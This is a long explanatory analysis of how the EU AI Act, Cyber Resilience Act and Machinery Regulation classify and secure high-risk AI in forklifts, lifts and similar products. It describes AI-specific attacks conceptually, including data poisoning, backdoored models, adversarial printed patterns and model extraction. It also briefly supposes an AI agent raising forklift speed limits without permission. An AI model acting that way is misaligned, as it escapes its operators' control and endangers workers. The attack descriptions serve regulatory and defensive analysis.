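An AI system can be high-risk because of what people use it for, such as selecting job applicants, or because of its role in a product. Under Article 6(1), which covers products, the system must be a safety component of a product, or itself a product, covered by one of the laws listed in the Act's Annex I. That product must also require a third-party conformity assessment, usually by a notified body. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), it makes no difference whether the AI is built into the product or supplied later as an update, an add-on or a remote service.

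Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it follows harmonised standards. In the Commission's view, a product covered by such a law still meets the condition, because the option affects only the procedure. Otherwise manufacturers could choose their own risk class. But under a new Article 6(1c), a product does not meet the condition if it needs an outside assessment only because of a risk such as radio interference.

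Under these rules, a person detector that no longer learns after sale could be high-risk when sold separately but not when built into a forklift, although failing to detect a person would do the same harm in both cases. A supplier who sells the detector separately can avoid a notified body only by following harmonised standards (or the Commission's substitute specifications), so the detector is high-risk on the Commission's reading. An ordinary forklift needs no outside check, so if its manufacturer builds in the same model, the model seems to be high-risk only if it counts as "self-evolving".

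### What counts as a safety component

The definition of "safety component" changed in July 2026 with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which the Official Journal of the European Union published as the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the amended text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component qualifies if either of these is true:

- It fulfils a safety function, which now means that its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property.
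- Its failure or malfunctioning endangers people's health and safety or property.

The provider, the company that markets the AI system under its own name, states the system's intended purpose in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. This gives it a lot of control over whether the system has a safety function, but much less over what happens when the system fails, which depends on the product's design.

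Two new paragraphs deal with AI meant for comfort or efficiency. Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as user assistance, performance optimisation or quality control. Under Article 6(1b), this exclusion does not apply to any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

The forklift's person detector is an easy case because its purpose is to prevent injuries. The Commission's draft gives almost the same example, a camera system that stops or slows a robot when someone enters its work cell.

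The warehouse may also use an AI route optimiser, which is meant to save time and so has no safety function. If it only decides which pallet a truck fetches next, a mistake causes a delay of a few minutes and Article 6(1a) excludes the optimiser. But if it can raise the speed limit or send trucks down a lane reserved for pedestrians, its failure would endanger people and it is a safety component. A safeguard elsewhere in the truck, such as the brake, might prevent an injury but would not necessarily change this result, because the Commission's draft describes endangerment as an increase in hazard. Similarly, the draft treats AI that tunes a gas appliance's combustion to save gas as a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide, but not AI that only schedules the heating.

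An AI intrusion detector is harder to classify. The draft treats AI components for cybersecurity as safety components if their failure could endanger people or property, and it counts both missed detections and false alarms as failures. A detector that sits inside the truck and can block suspicious messages is clearly a safety component, because a false alarm could block the brake command and leave the truck rolling towards a person.

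If the detector only sends alerts to an analyst, it is less clear whether missing an attack counts as endangering anyone. Arguably it can, even though the attacker creates the hazard, because most people would accept that a broken smoke alarm endangers people even though it does not start the fire. But if every missed attack counted, nearly every intrusion detector on a dangerous machine would be a safety component. The draft requires more than a theoretical possibility of danger, so the answer probably depends on how directly a missed attack would lead to a dangerous movement. A detector that monitors only the warehouse's office network is not part of the truck, so it falls outside the definition. For critical infrastructure, a recital of the Act excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, but the draft does not extend that exclusion to products.

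The new wording also leaves a gap for systems that endanger only property. The definition covers harm to property as well as people, but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. A route optimiser whose failure could send a driverless truck into a rack of goods, with nobody around, meets the definition. Yet Article 6(1a) may exclude it, and Article 6(1b) does not clearly reverse that exclusion.

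The European Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, so they quote the definition as it stood before the amendment. Their reading of "safety function" is close to the new text, and most of their examples should still hold. The Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance firm Secure Privacy. The guidelines still appeared to be a draft in early December. Even the final version will not be binding. The introductory part of the draft, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (European Commission, 2026), states that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

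### Two lists of product laws

A manufacturer's obligations for high-risk AI depend on which section of Annex I lists the relevant product law. Section A covers toys, lifts, radio equipment, pressure equipment and medical devices, among others. High-risk AI in these products must meet the Act's requirements directly, and compliance is checked during the product's usual conformity assessment. A notified body that examines a medical device will therefore also examine whether its AI is robust and secure. If the product law lets a manufacturer that follows harmonised standards carry out its own assessment, the manufacturer may use that option only if it has also followed standards or substitute specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

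Section B covers products such as cars, tractors, aircraft, trains and marine equipment. Article 6(1) still determines whether their AI is high-risk, but hardly any of the Act's other provisions apply. The manufacturer's duties come from the sector's own law, once legislators or the Commission have written AI requirements into it. They can then fit the requirements to existing vehicle or aircraft approvals, but protection can differ between sectors as a result. The July amendment moved machinery, including the forklift, from Section A to Section B.

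### Article 15, clause by clause

Article 15 sets the requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It remains relevant to the forklift because the Commission must reflect the Act's requirements in the new AI rules for machinery. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Nolte, Rateike and Finck examine Article 15 in detail and find several of its terms unclear.

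Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle. The Act defines neither "consistent" nor "lifecycle". Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

Under Article 15(3), the provider must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The provider chooses the metrics, and a poor choice can make a dangerous system look accurate. If 10 out of 1,000 images show a person, a model that never detects anyone is still right 99% of the time. For a model that detects people near a forklift, the share of people missed is far more informative.

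The choice also affects measurements of robustness. Researchers often measure robustness by how much accuracy falls when they alter the images. By that measure, a model whose accuracy drops from 70% to 69% is more robust than one that drops from 99% to 95%, even though the second is still far more accurate on the altered images and would be the better model to use on a forklift.

Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, especially those from interaction with people or other systems. Providers must take technical and organisational measures, and the article mentions backups as one way to achieve robustness. A laser scanner that can trigger the forklift's brake when the camera fails would be such a backup.

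The same paragraph covers feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after sale. Suppose the forklift saves images only when it detects a person, and its model continues to learn from them. The people it misses never enter the training data, so the model cannot learn from those mistakes. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers may also have to address feedback loops in models that do not continue to learn, because such loops can affect their accuracy too.

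Article 15(5) covers cybersecurity. High-risk systems must be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The provider's technical solutions must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures against five threats specific to AI:

| Threat | What it involves | Example on the forklift |
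|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulated training data | Someone labels photographs of crouching workers as empty aisles |
| Model poisoning | A manipulated model or pre-trained component | A supplier delivers a model with a hidden trigger |
| Adversarial examples, or model evasion | Inputs designed to cause a mistake | A printed pattern hides the person wearing it |
| Confidentiality attacks | Extraction of information about the model or its training data | A competitor copies the model by querying it repeatedly |
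| Model flaws | Not defined | Possibly a weakness that makes one of the other attacks easier |

The term "model flaws" has no established meaning in machine learning. Nolte and colleagues suggest it means flaws that let an attacker exploit AI-specific vulnerabilities.

To identify these vulnerabilities, they propose imagining that the AI model is replaced with a program that follows fixed rules written by people. If the vulnerability disappears, it is specific to AI. The printed pattern exploits an AI-specific vulnerability, because it would not work on a laser scanner with a fixed stopping distance. An update channel that accepts unsigned files would be just as dangerous with a rule-based program, so it is an ordinary vulnerability. But an attacker could use that channel to install a poisoned model, so a provider who protected only against AI-specific vulnerabilities could still face one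 of the listed threats.

Nolte and colleagues conclude that the robustness requirement is stricter than the cybersecurity requirement, because systems must be "as resilient as possible" to faults but only "resilient" to attacks. They suggest this may be because a provider has more control over faults than over attacks. They also note that Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions, whereas Article 15(4) includes organisational ones. This omission is strange because deciding who may use the key that signs the forklift's updates is an organisational measure and one of the forklift's most important defences. Deployers, the companies that use a high-risk system, must take both technical and organisational measures to follow its instructions, but they do not control the manufacturer's signing key.

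The Act regulates the whole AI system, while most research tests only the model. Nolte and colleagues propose assessing each component individually and combining the results. This would work poorly for the forklift if the assessors treated the camera and scanner as independent even though both receive updates from the same server. Nolte and colleagues recognise that technical solutions can depend on one another and recommend describing such problems formally.

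How much resilience is enough also depends on Article 9, which requires the provider to repeat and update a risk management process covering risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Some risk may remain if it is acceptable, and the provider must strike an appropriate balance between the measures it takes to meet the Act's requirements. If adversarial training would make the forklift's detector harder to fool but worse at detecting people in ordinary images, the provider would weigh these effects in this process. Article 9 does not require a joint analysis of accidents and attacks, but a provider who assesses them in two unconnected processes will struggle to show that it balanced them.

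### The same input by accident or by design

The EU's Cybersecurity Act defines a cyber threat broadly enough to include accidents. The AI Act instead assigns unintentional causes to robustness and intentional ones to cybersecurity, a split that Nolte and colleagues call artificial and trace to the Act's drafting. The 2019 ethics guidelines that the Act builds on and a 2020 Commission white paper both treated resistance to attacks as part of robustness. The Commission moved it to cybersecurity in its first draft of the Act in 2021, but a recital in the final Act still describes it as "technical robustness".

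The difference between the broader and narrower definitions matters when a provider has a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act. Article 42(2) of the AI Act allows the certificate to count towards the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15, as far as it covers them. Nolte and colleagues point out that this suggests the broader definition applies, although Article 15 itself uses the narrower one. A new rule does something similar for products under the Cyber Resilience Act.

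Suppose a clothing company sells a striped safety vest that happens to make the forklift's model fail to detect the wearer. The cause is unintentional, so Article 15(4) applies and the system must be as resilient as possible. If an attacker prints the same stripes on a jacket so that the model fails to detect someone, Article 15(5) applies, with its apparently lower standard. But the camera receives the same image in both cases, so the model cannot distinguish the attack from the accident. The manufacturer has to comply with both paragraphs, so in practice the stricter one governs any input that could also occur by accident. The lower standard matters only for inputs that would rarely arise without an attacker.

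Some cases do not fit the division well. The angry employee who smears grease on the lens acts deliberately, but he works with the truck, so he may not be an "unauthorised third party". An AI agent that raises the forklifts' speed limit without permission has no malicious intent. Article 15(4) probably covers this case, because it includes errors that arise from interaction with other systems, but the remedy is access control, a security measure.

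The split is still useful for testing, because accidents and attacks need different tests. It does little harm if the same provider must meet both requirements, but it is more of a problem when a standard or certificate covers only one. General-purpose models with systemic risk (broadly, the most capable ones) are a more extreme case. Article 55 requires cybersecurity for them but, according to Nolte and colleagues, has no explicit equivalent of the robustness requirement.

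### Limits on duplicated requirements

Makers of Section A products often have similar duties under two laws. A medical device manufacturer, for example, already manages risks under medical device law. Article 9(10) of the AI Act allows it to add the AI-specific risks to that process instead of starting another.

A new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit particular requirements of the Act. It can do this only if a Section A law gives equivalent or better protection of health, safety or fundamental rights and the overall level of protection does not fall. The power covers the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, including those on robustness and cybersecurity, and the duties in Articles 17 to 25. The Commission must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027, and either Parliament or the Council can block them. Until the rules apply, manufacturers cannot decide for themselves that a requirement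 is redundant.

The Commission will have to compare the laws closely. If a sector's law required manufacturers to protect software against intruders but did not mention training data, the Commission could reasonably limit the overlapping duties on access control. It should keep the duty to guard against data poisoning, because limiting all of Article 15(5) would lower the level of protection, which Article 2(13) forbids.

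### Application dates and missing standards

The requirements for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under Article 6(1). Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

The July amendment postponed these dates partly because the standards were late. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). By late October 2026 only one harmonised standard was available.

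That standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and it gained legal effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The standard helps a company organise its work, but it gives the forklift's manufacturer no limit on how often a camera may miss a person and no list of attacks the model should withstand.

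The AI cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is still a draft. The May 2026 version, in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is meant to support Article 15(5). Under the draft, the provider considers the circumstances of use, then the vulnerabilities, threats and risks, and then chooses measures. For each of the five threats in Article 15(5), the draft covers how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control an attack. It also sets requirements for documentation and testing, including tests by people who act as attackers. The public comment period ended on 15 July 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026) from DIN, the German standards institute.

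DIN notes that the draft does not cover conventional cybersecurity. A manufacturer could therefore use it for the printed pattern but would need other standards for the unsigned update. The draft's organisational controls are only recommendations, which matches the omission in Article 15(5). Risk management has a separate draft standard, prEN 18228, which also went out for comment in May, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). A clause in the cybersecurity draft links it to the system's risk controls, so a provider can connect the two.

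Makers of high-risk Section A products will be unable to use the self-assessment option that depends on harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute specifications until these cover all the requirements. The people who write the standards also have considerable influence over what an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity means in practice. In November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness about their work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

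The July amendment also requires the Commission to request standards that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and their sector's law together. The Commission must make this request "without undue delay", but the amendment sets no deadline for finishing the standards.

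## When one cybersecurity assessment counts under two laws

Many high-risk AI systems also come under the Cyber Resilience Act because they connect to a network. Both this law and the AI Act require cybersecurity, so a manufacturer could have to prove the same thing twice. EU legislators tried to prevent this with a deeming rule, which treats compliance with one law as compliance with part of another.

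### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers "products with digital elements". These are hardware and software products whose intended or foreseeable use includes a direct or indirect data connection to a device or network. Both the connected forklift and a person detector that a supplier sells separately as software meet this definition.

The act does not apply to medical devices, to cars and other vehicles covered by the EU's 2019 vehicle safety regulation, to certified aviation products or to marine equipment. It also exempts spare parts identical to the components they replace, and products made exclusively for defence or national security. The Commission can exempt further products if the rules for their sector provide at least the same level of protection.

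The essential requirements come in two lists. The list for products begins with a general duty to ensure a level of cybersecurity appropriate to the risks. Thirteen specific requirements follow, and the manufacturer's risk assessment determines which apply. For example, a product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale, keep out unauthorised users, protect its data, commands and programs against manipulation, and keep its essential functions available even after an incident. A forklift that installs unsigned updates would fail several of these requirements.

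The other list has eight duties for handling vulnerabilities. For example, the manufacturer must keep a machine-readable inventory of the product's software components, test the product's security regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay and distribute updates securely.

The risk assessment must address safety because its purpose is to prevent incidents and minimise their impact, "including in relation to the health and safety of users". The act takes its definition of cybersecurity from the Cybersecurity Act, which also includes other people affected by a threat. A forklift manufacturer would therefore be unwise to ignore workers who walk past the machine, even though they are not obviously its users. Authorities can also order measures against a product that complies with the act if it presents a significant cybersecurity risk and endangers anyone's health or safety.

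Reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, but most of these obligations apply from 11 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirmed in September. Products already on the market by the December 2027 date have to meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies them later.

### Three conditions

A passenger lift illustrates the deeming rule better than the forklift, because Article 15 of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. Suppose an AI model uses a camera to keep the doors open while someone is in the doorway, and a network link allows remote maintenance. Lifts must pass an outside check before sale and are listed in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, so the model is high-risk and must meet Article 15. The network link brings the lift under the Cyber Resilience Act.

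Under Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act, such a product counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if:

1. it meets the essential requirements for products;
2. the manufacturer's processes meet the requirements for handling vulnerabilities; and
3. the EU declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act demonstrates the level of cybersecurity that Article 15 requires.

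The July 2026 amendment added a matching rule to the AI Act. Under the new Article 42(3), in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, a high-risk system covered by the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it fulfils the conditions in Article 12(1) of that act. The conditions are unchanged, so the main benefit is that people who read only the AI Act will find the rule.

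The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) describes the rule in terms of the two sets of essential requirements. Meeting those does not automatically make the lift compliant with Article 15, because the manufacturer must also show in the declaration that the lift reaches the level Article 15 requires. This seems circular, but it makes more sense if the rule is about evidence. The manufacturer may use its work under the Cyber Resilience Act to show that it meets Article 15, provided that work covers what Article 15 requires. A recital supports this reading by limiting the effect to requirements that the declaration covers.

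The declaration is a short form with the product's name, the relevant laws and standards, and a signature. It has no obvious place for test results, so any real demonstration has to be in the supporting technical documentation.

The two laws also start at different times. A new lift sold in January 2028 will have to meet the Cyber Resilience Act, but the AI Act's requirements for high-risk products apply only from 2 August 2028.

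### Who checks

For products under the deeming rule, the AI Act's conformity assessment normally replaces the one in the Cyber Resilience Act. For the lift, the AI Act refers to the procedure in lift law. The notified body that examines the lift can therefore also check its AI and cybersecurity, if the authorities have verified that the body is competent in cybersecurity. After sale, the authority that enforces the AI Act also enforces the Cyber Resilience Act for these products.

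Products that the Cyber Resilience Act classes as "important" or "critical" are an exception. Important products include password managers, network management systems and baby monitors in class I, and firewalls and intrusion detection systems in class II. Critical products include smart meter gateways and smartcards. If the AI Act would let the provider assess such a product alone, the Cyber Resilience Act's procedures apply to its cybersecurity instead, but the provider can still assess everything else alone.

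| Type of product | Who assesses cybersecurity if the AI Act allows self-assessment |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | The manufacturer |
| Important, class I | The manufacturer, if it fully applies harmonised standards, the Commission's substitute specifications or a suitable EU certification scheme; otherwise a notified body |
| Important, class II | A notified body, or an EU certification scheme where one is available |
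| Critical | An EU certification scheme if the Commission has made it compulsory; otherwise as for class II |

These categories reflect a product's role in cybersecurity more than the physical harm it can do. A connected forklift can crush someone, yet it is not an important product, while a connected baby monitor is. A product also does not become important just because it contains an important product. An intrusion detector needs an outside check when sold separately, but building one into a forklift does not mean the forklift needs that check.

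### The argument for a single assessment

The case for the deeming rule depends on three premises:

1. The requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act cover every attack that Article 15 names.
2. The risk assessment follows an attack's consequences through to physical harm.
3. Whoever checks the assessment understands AI well enough to notice what is missing.

If all three are true, a separate cybersecurity assessment under the AI Act would reveal little new. Poisoned training data is a good test of this, because the attack happens long before anyone installs the lift. Suppose a contractor labelling photographs for the lift's manufacturer deliberately marks people with walking frames as empty doorways. The finished model lets the doors close on people with walking frames. Its overall test score hardly changes, because few test images show a walking frame.

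The essential requirements do not mention training data. The closest one requires a product to protect the integrity of the data it stores, transmits or otherwise processes, but the lift never processes the training photographs. They stay on a computer at the manufacturer or the contractor, and the lift receives only the trained model. The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities does not help while the manufacturer is unaware of the false labels. Manufacturers must also take care that components from other companies do not compromise a product's security. This would apply to a poisoned model that the manufacturer bought, but less clearly to a set of labelled photographs.

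A recital partly fills the gap by stating that the risk assessment for a high-risk AI system should take into account "AI specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning or adversarial attacks". Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but do not create duties of their own. However, the declaration must also demonstrate the level required by Article 15. Together, the recital and this condition give a strong reason to think that a manufacturer cannot use the deeming rule without dealing with poisoning. The premise about coverage is therefore true only if manufacturers read the essential requirements together with Article 15. A manufacturer who treats the essential requirements as a checklist could easily miss the false labels.

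Even a manufacturer who considers poisoning may not consider the injury it could cause. Passengers are clearly users of a lift, so the risk assessment has to consider their health and safety. But another recital leaves safety risks that result from a security breach to other product laws. A security team could therefore record that someone might corrupt the model and leave the rest to the lift engineers. The engineers know how hard the doors close and whether a light beam would stop them, but they may never have considered that someone could falsify the labels. The Cyber Resilience Act allows manufacturers of high-risk AI systems to include the cybersecurity assessment in a risk assessment that another law requires. Combining the assessments would bring the two teams together, but it is optional.

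Whether the assessor understands AI depends on the procedure. The lift's notified body must assess the model against the AI Act and can examine the training data where relevant. It might still miss a few hundred false labels among a million photographs, but it would have reason to ask who labelled the photographs and how the manufacturer checked the labels.

With important products, the assessor may know less about AI. For example, an electricity supplier's network management software might have an AI component that prevents dangerous failures. The AI Act lets the provider assess such a system itself, but the software is in class I under the Cyber Resilience Act, so a notified body has to check its cybersecurity unless the provider can rely on standards, specifications or certification. That body's staff must know the essential requirements and the relevant standards, but the Cyber Resilience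 Act does not require them to know anything about machine learning. The exception is meant to preserve a high level of assurance, yet it could leave the risk of poisoned data to be assessed by someone with no experience of it. If the provider can assess the software itself, no outsider will check the training data.

Defenders of the rule can reply that a second assessment would add cost without adding protection. Taylor Wessing points out that the rule avoids double checks within companies and by regulators. If one notified body has tested whether the lift rejects a forged update, a second is unlikely to learn much by repeating the test. Assessors may also be scarce, and repeating a test takes time they could spend on a product nobody has examined. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, member states must aim to have enough notified bodies by 11 December 2026 to avoid holding up products.

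This is a good reply for forged updates, where both laws require much the same evidence. It is weaker for poisoned data, because a second assessor working from Article 15 would have to consider an attack that the essential requirements do not name. But the manufacturer can add that attack to the first assessment, which costs much less than a second one. The deeming rule is therefore worth keeping, provided assessors insist on evidence for each attack named in Article 15 before they accept that a product meets the required level.

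### Requirements and products outside the rule

The rule does not affect the AI Act's accuracy and robustness requirements, which the lift's manufacturer still has to meet separately. Some of the evidence will overlap. For example, one test of a pattern that hides people from the camera can help show both robustness and cybersecurity.

Most accidental causes of harm also remain outside the cybersecurity assessment. The Cyber Resilience Act extends somewhat beyond attacks, because its definition of an incident covers events that impair a product's ability to protect its data or functions. An update that accidentally corrupts the model could qualify as an incident. A model's failure to detect a child in dim light normally would not, because its data are intact and it is not good enough at recognising children.

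The rule helps only if a product comes under the Cyber Resilience Act and Article 15 applies to it directly:

| Product | Cyber Resilience Act | Article 15 applies directly | Can the rule help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected lift with a high-risk door camera | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Installed software that ranks job applicants | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| High-risk AI software that detects tumours | No | Yes | No, the provider must meet Article 15 separately |
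| Connected forklift with a person detector | Yes | No | No |
| Connected thermostat whose AI only saves energy | Yes | No | No |
| Car with automatic braking | No | No | No |

The AI in medical devices must often meet Article 15 of the AI Act, but manufacturers cannot use the Cyber Resilience Act to show that it does. This is the most notable gap, because a security failure in a medical device can kill a patient. Medical device law does, however, have its own security requirements.

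The forklift's detector can still be high-risk, and Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act refers all high-risk systems within its scope to the AI Act's assessment procedure. But that procedure no longer applies to machinery, which was still in Section A when legislators wrote Article 12 in 2024. The sensible solution is for the manufacturer to follow the procedures in the Cyber Resilience Act and machinery law, as a recital on machinery already recommends. For an ordinary forklift, this would let the manufacturer assess cybersecurity without an outside assessor.

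### The Commission's guidance

On 27 July 2026 the Commission published its first guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act. CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance to support implementation of the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that the guidance contains 67 practical examples and explains which products the act covers, when a change counts as a substantial modification, how long manufacturers must support their products, and how to carry out the risk assessment. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that market surveillance authorities and notified bodies are expected to consult it.

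The guidance appears to offer little help with the deeming rule. The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) mentioned the relationship with the AI Act only as a topic for possible later guidance. The draft's section on other legislation covered vehicles and the validity of older certificates. CADE's summary of the final version does not mention the AI Act, but reports that the Commission may issue more guidance. No separate guidance on how the two acts interact seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

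Standards do not yet fill this gap. At the end of July 2026, the Official Journal had not cited any harmonised standard for the Cyber Resilience Act, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). The timeline on the European Commission's web page *Cyber Resilience Act* listed the first standards for the third quarter of 2026 and more by 30 October 2027. Even when these standards are ready, the lift's manufacturer may also need prEN 18282, the draft standard on AI cybersecurity, for its single assessment.

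## How machinery, vehicle, aviation and medical device law join the two

Forklifts, cars, aircraft and medical devices all fall outside the rule that lets one cybersecurity assessment count under two laws, so their sector laws have to connect security with safety. All four sectors' laws do this at some point, but they differ in where they require someone to trace a security weakness to a possible injury and in who checks the result.

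### Corruption and control in the Machinery Regulation

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. Two sections of its Annex III, which lists the essential requirements, deal with interference.

Section 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, has four main requirements:

- Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation.
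- The manufacturer must identify the software and data on which the machine's compliance depends, and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. Hardware that gives access to them needs the same protection.
- The machine must be able to show at any time which of its installed software it needs to operate safely.
- It must collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration, whether legitimate or not.

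Under Section 1.2.1, control systems must withstand intended and unintended external influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. Hardware faults, errors in the control logic and foreseeable human mistakes must not lead to a hazardous situation either.

To apply these sections, a manufacturer has to work out what the machine would do if someone interfered with it. For example, if an intruder could change the forklift's detection threshold, the manufacturer has to ask whether the forklift would still brake for a person.

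The unsigned update from the earlier examples violates section 1.1.9. The printed pattern that hides a person probably does not violate it, because nobody connects a device or corrupts any data, and the camera transmits a true picture. But section 1.2.1 covers the pattern as an outside influence, at least once the attack is well enough known to be foreseeable. The same sentence of that section covers the striped safety vest that confuses the model by accident. Machinery law therefore handles these two cases better than the AI Act, which puts the vest under robustness and the pattern under cybersecurity, with different wording for each.

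It is harder to tell whether section 1.1.9 covers poisoned training data, because the training photographs never enter the machine. A manufacturer could reasonably read the section's duty to protect critical data as including or excluding them. The lift example raised the same difficulty under the Cyber Resilience Act.

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind a stack of boxes. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The Machinery Regulation only partly solves this. Control systems must keep a log of interventions and safety software versions for five years, so investigators could find out whether someone had replaced the model. But only "self-evolving" systems must also record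 data on their safety decisions and keep it for one year, so a model that the manufacturer froze before sale may leave no record of what it detected. Both records exist solely to demonstrate compliance to an authority that makes a reasoned request, so the regulation gives the driver no right to see them.

### A standard that starts from the safety functions

The European standards organisation CENELEC is preparing a standard for these requirements, EN 50742. According to *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, an article by IBF Solutions, which sells software to safety engineers, the manufacturer first lists the parts whose manipulation would directly affect safety. It then examines how an attacker could reach them and estimates the likelihood of an attack by comparing the attacker's likely abilities with the effort required. Finally, it uses that likelihood and the severity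 of the possible injury to set a security level for each safety function. The levels run from SRSL0, for completely isolated networks, to SRSL3, for an attack that is highly probable or almost certain.

For the forklift, the list would include the model file, the detection threshold and the link between controller and brake. A forklift that receives updates over the internet would need a higher level than the same forklift with no network connection, although both could cause the same injuries. Manufacturers that already use IEC 62443, the industrial security standard, can follow it instead of the new procedure.

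This is close to a joint analysis, but it depends on the safety engineers' earlier work. IBF Solutions explains that the standard is meant to keep known safety functions effective, not to identify new hazards. If the safety engineers missed that the route optimiser can raise the speed limit, the security analysis will not cover what happens when an attacker takes over the optimiser. CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026) also excludes the safety of control systems from the standard's scope, so the manufacturer needs another standard to show that the brake works reliably.

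The procedure can also create the kind of conflict described earlier. When the safety control system detects manipulated data, the machine must go into a safe state, which for a forklift normally means stopping. Even an attacker who can only corrupt messages could therefore halt the fleet. The manufacturer would have to decide separately whether that is acceptable.

### Who checks a machine

The manufacturer of an ordinary forklift assesses its own product, but a supplier who sells a person detector separately can do so only by following harmonised standards or substitute specifications. No harmonised standard covered the new requirements on interference when the Commission's machinery experts met in April 2026. According to the draft minutes, *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (European Commission, 2026), manufacturers may need a notified body for this reason. A missing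 security standard can therefore mean that a safety product previously assessed by its manufacturer needs an outside assessor.

For products with a certificate under the old Machinery Directive, the minutes describe supplementary certificates that cover only cybersecurity, only AI safety or both. The manufacturer then does not have to repeat tests of unchanged parts. However, the assessor who examines the update channel may never see the stopping-distance calculations, which are needed to judge whether a delayed brake command would injure someone.

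The requirements do not apply yet, so the evidence on practice concerns preparation. CENELEC planned to publish EN 50742 in October 2026 and hoped it would be cited in the Official Journal before January. According to IBF Solutions, the standard was still in its final vote on 5 October. The experts were also reviewing around 670 existing machinery standards, and participants worried that many would only partly cover the new requirements on cybersecurity and AI. In *Cyber Meets Safety* (2025), published by the testing company Intertek, its engineer Paul Yu writes that safety engineers often still lack a common language with their colleagues in cybersecurity and AI. This is one engineer's impression, and Intertek sells related assessments, but it matches the survey of safety practitioners mentioned earlier.

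Manufacturers' associations asked for more time. *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), published by CECIMO, the association of machine tool makers, proposed waiting until 11 December 2027, when most of the Cyber Resilience Act starts to apply, so that companies could prepare for both laws at once. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports the associations' estimate that compliance costs more than one million euros per platform architecture, mostly to pay six full-time employees for two years. The estimate comes from companies that want a delay, and the cost can be spread over many models built on the same platform, but a small manufacturer would find that hard to do.

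The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed any delay. It argued that protective measures increasingly depend on networked controls and cannot protect workers unless those controls are secure. It also pointed out that the Cyber Resilience Act does not fully cover the machinery requirements, and that buyers would be unable to tell protected machines from unprotected ones. In April the Commission told the expert group that it foresaw no delay. The unions have the better argument on the date, because the duplication would last less than eleven months and workers are already at risk. Industry is right that companies should have had the standard earlier.

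### The move out of the AI Act

The July 2026 amendment moved machinery to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so the Machinery Regulation needs its own requirements for high-risk AI. In the text published by the Future of Life Institute, the Commission must add them to the regulation's Annex III through delegated acts, detailed rules that Parliament or the Council can block. The new requirements must reflect those the AI Act sets for high-risk systems, including Article 15, and its duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028 and give protection consistent with the AI Act's.

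A new Article 20(10) is meant to help manufacturers until the Commission has cited machinery standards for high-risk AI. Under it, an AI system that complies with the relevant AI Act standards is presumed to meet the requirements for high-risk AI in Annex III. So far this helps very little, because the Commission has yet to add those requirements and the only harmonised AI Act standard available in late October 2026 was the one on quality management.

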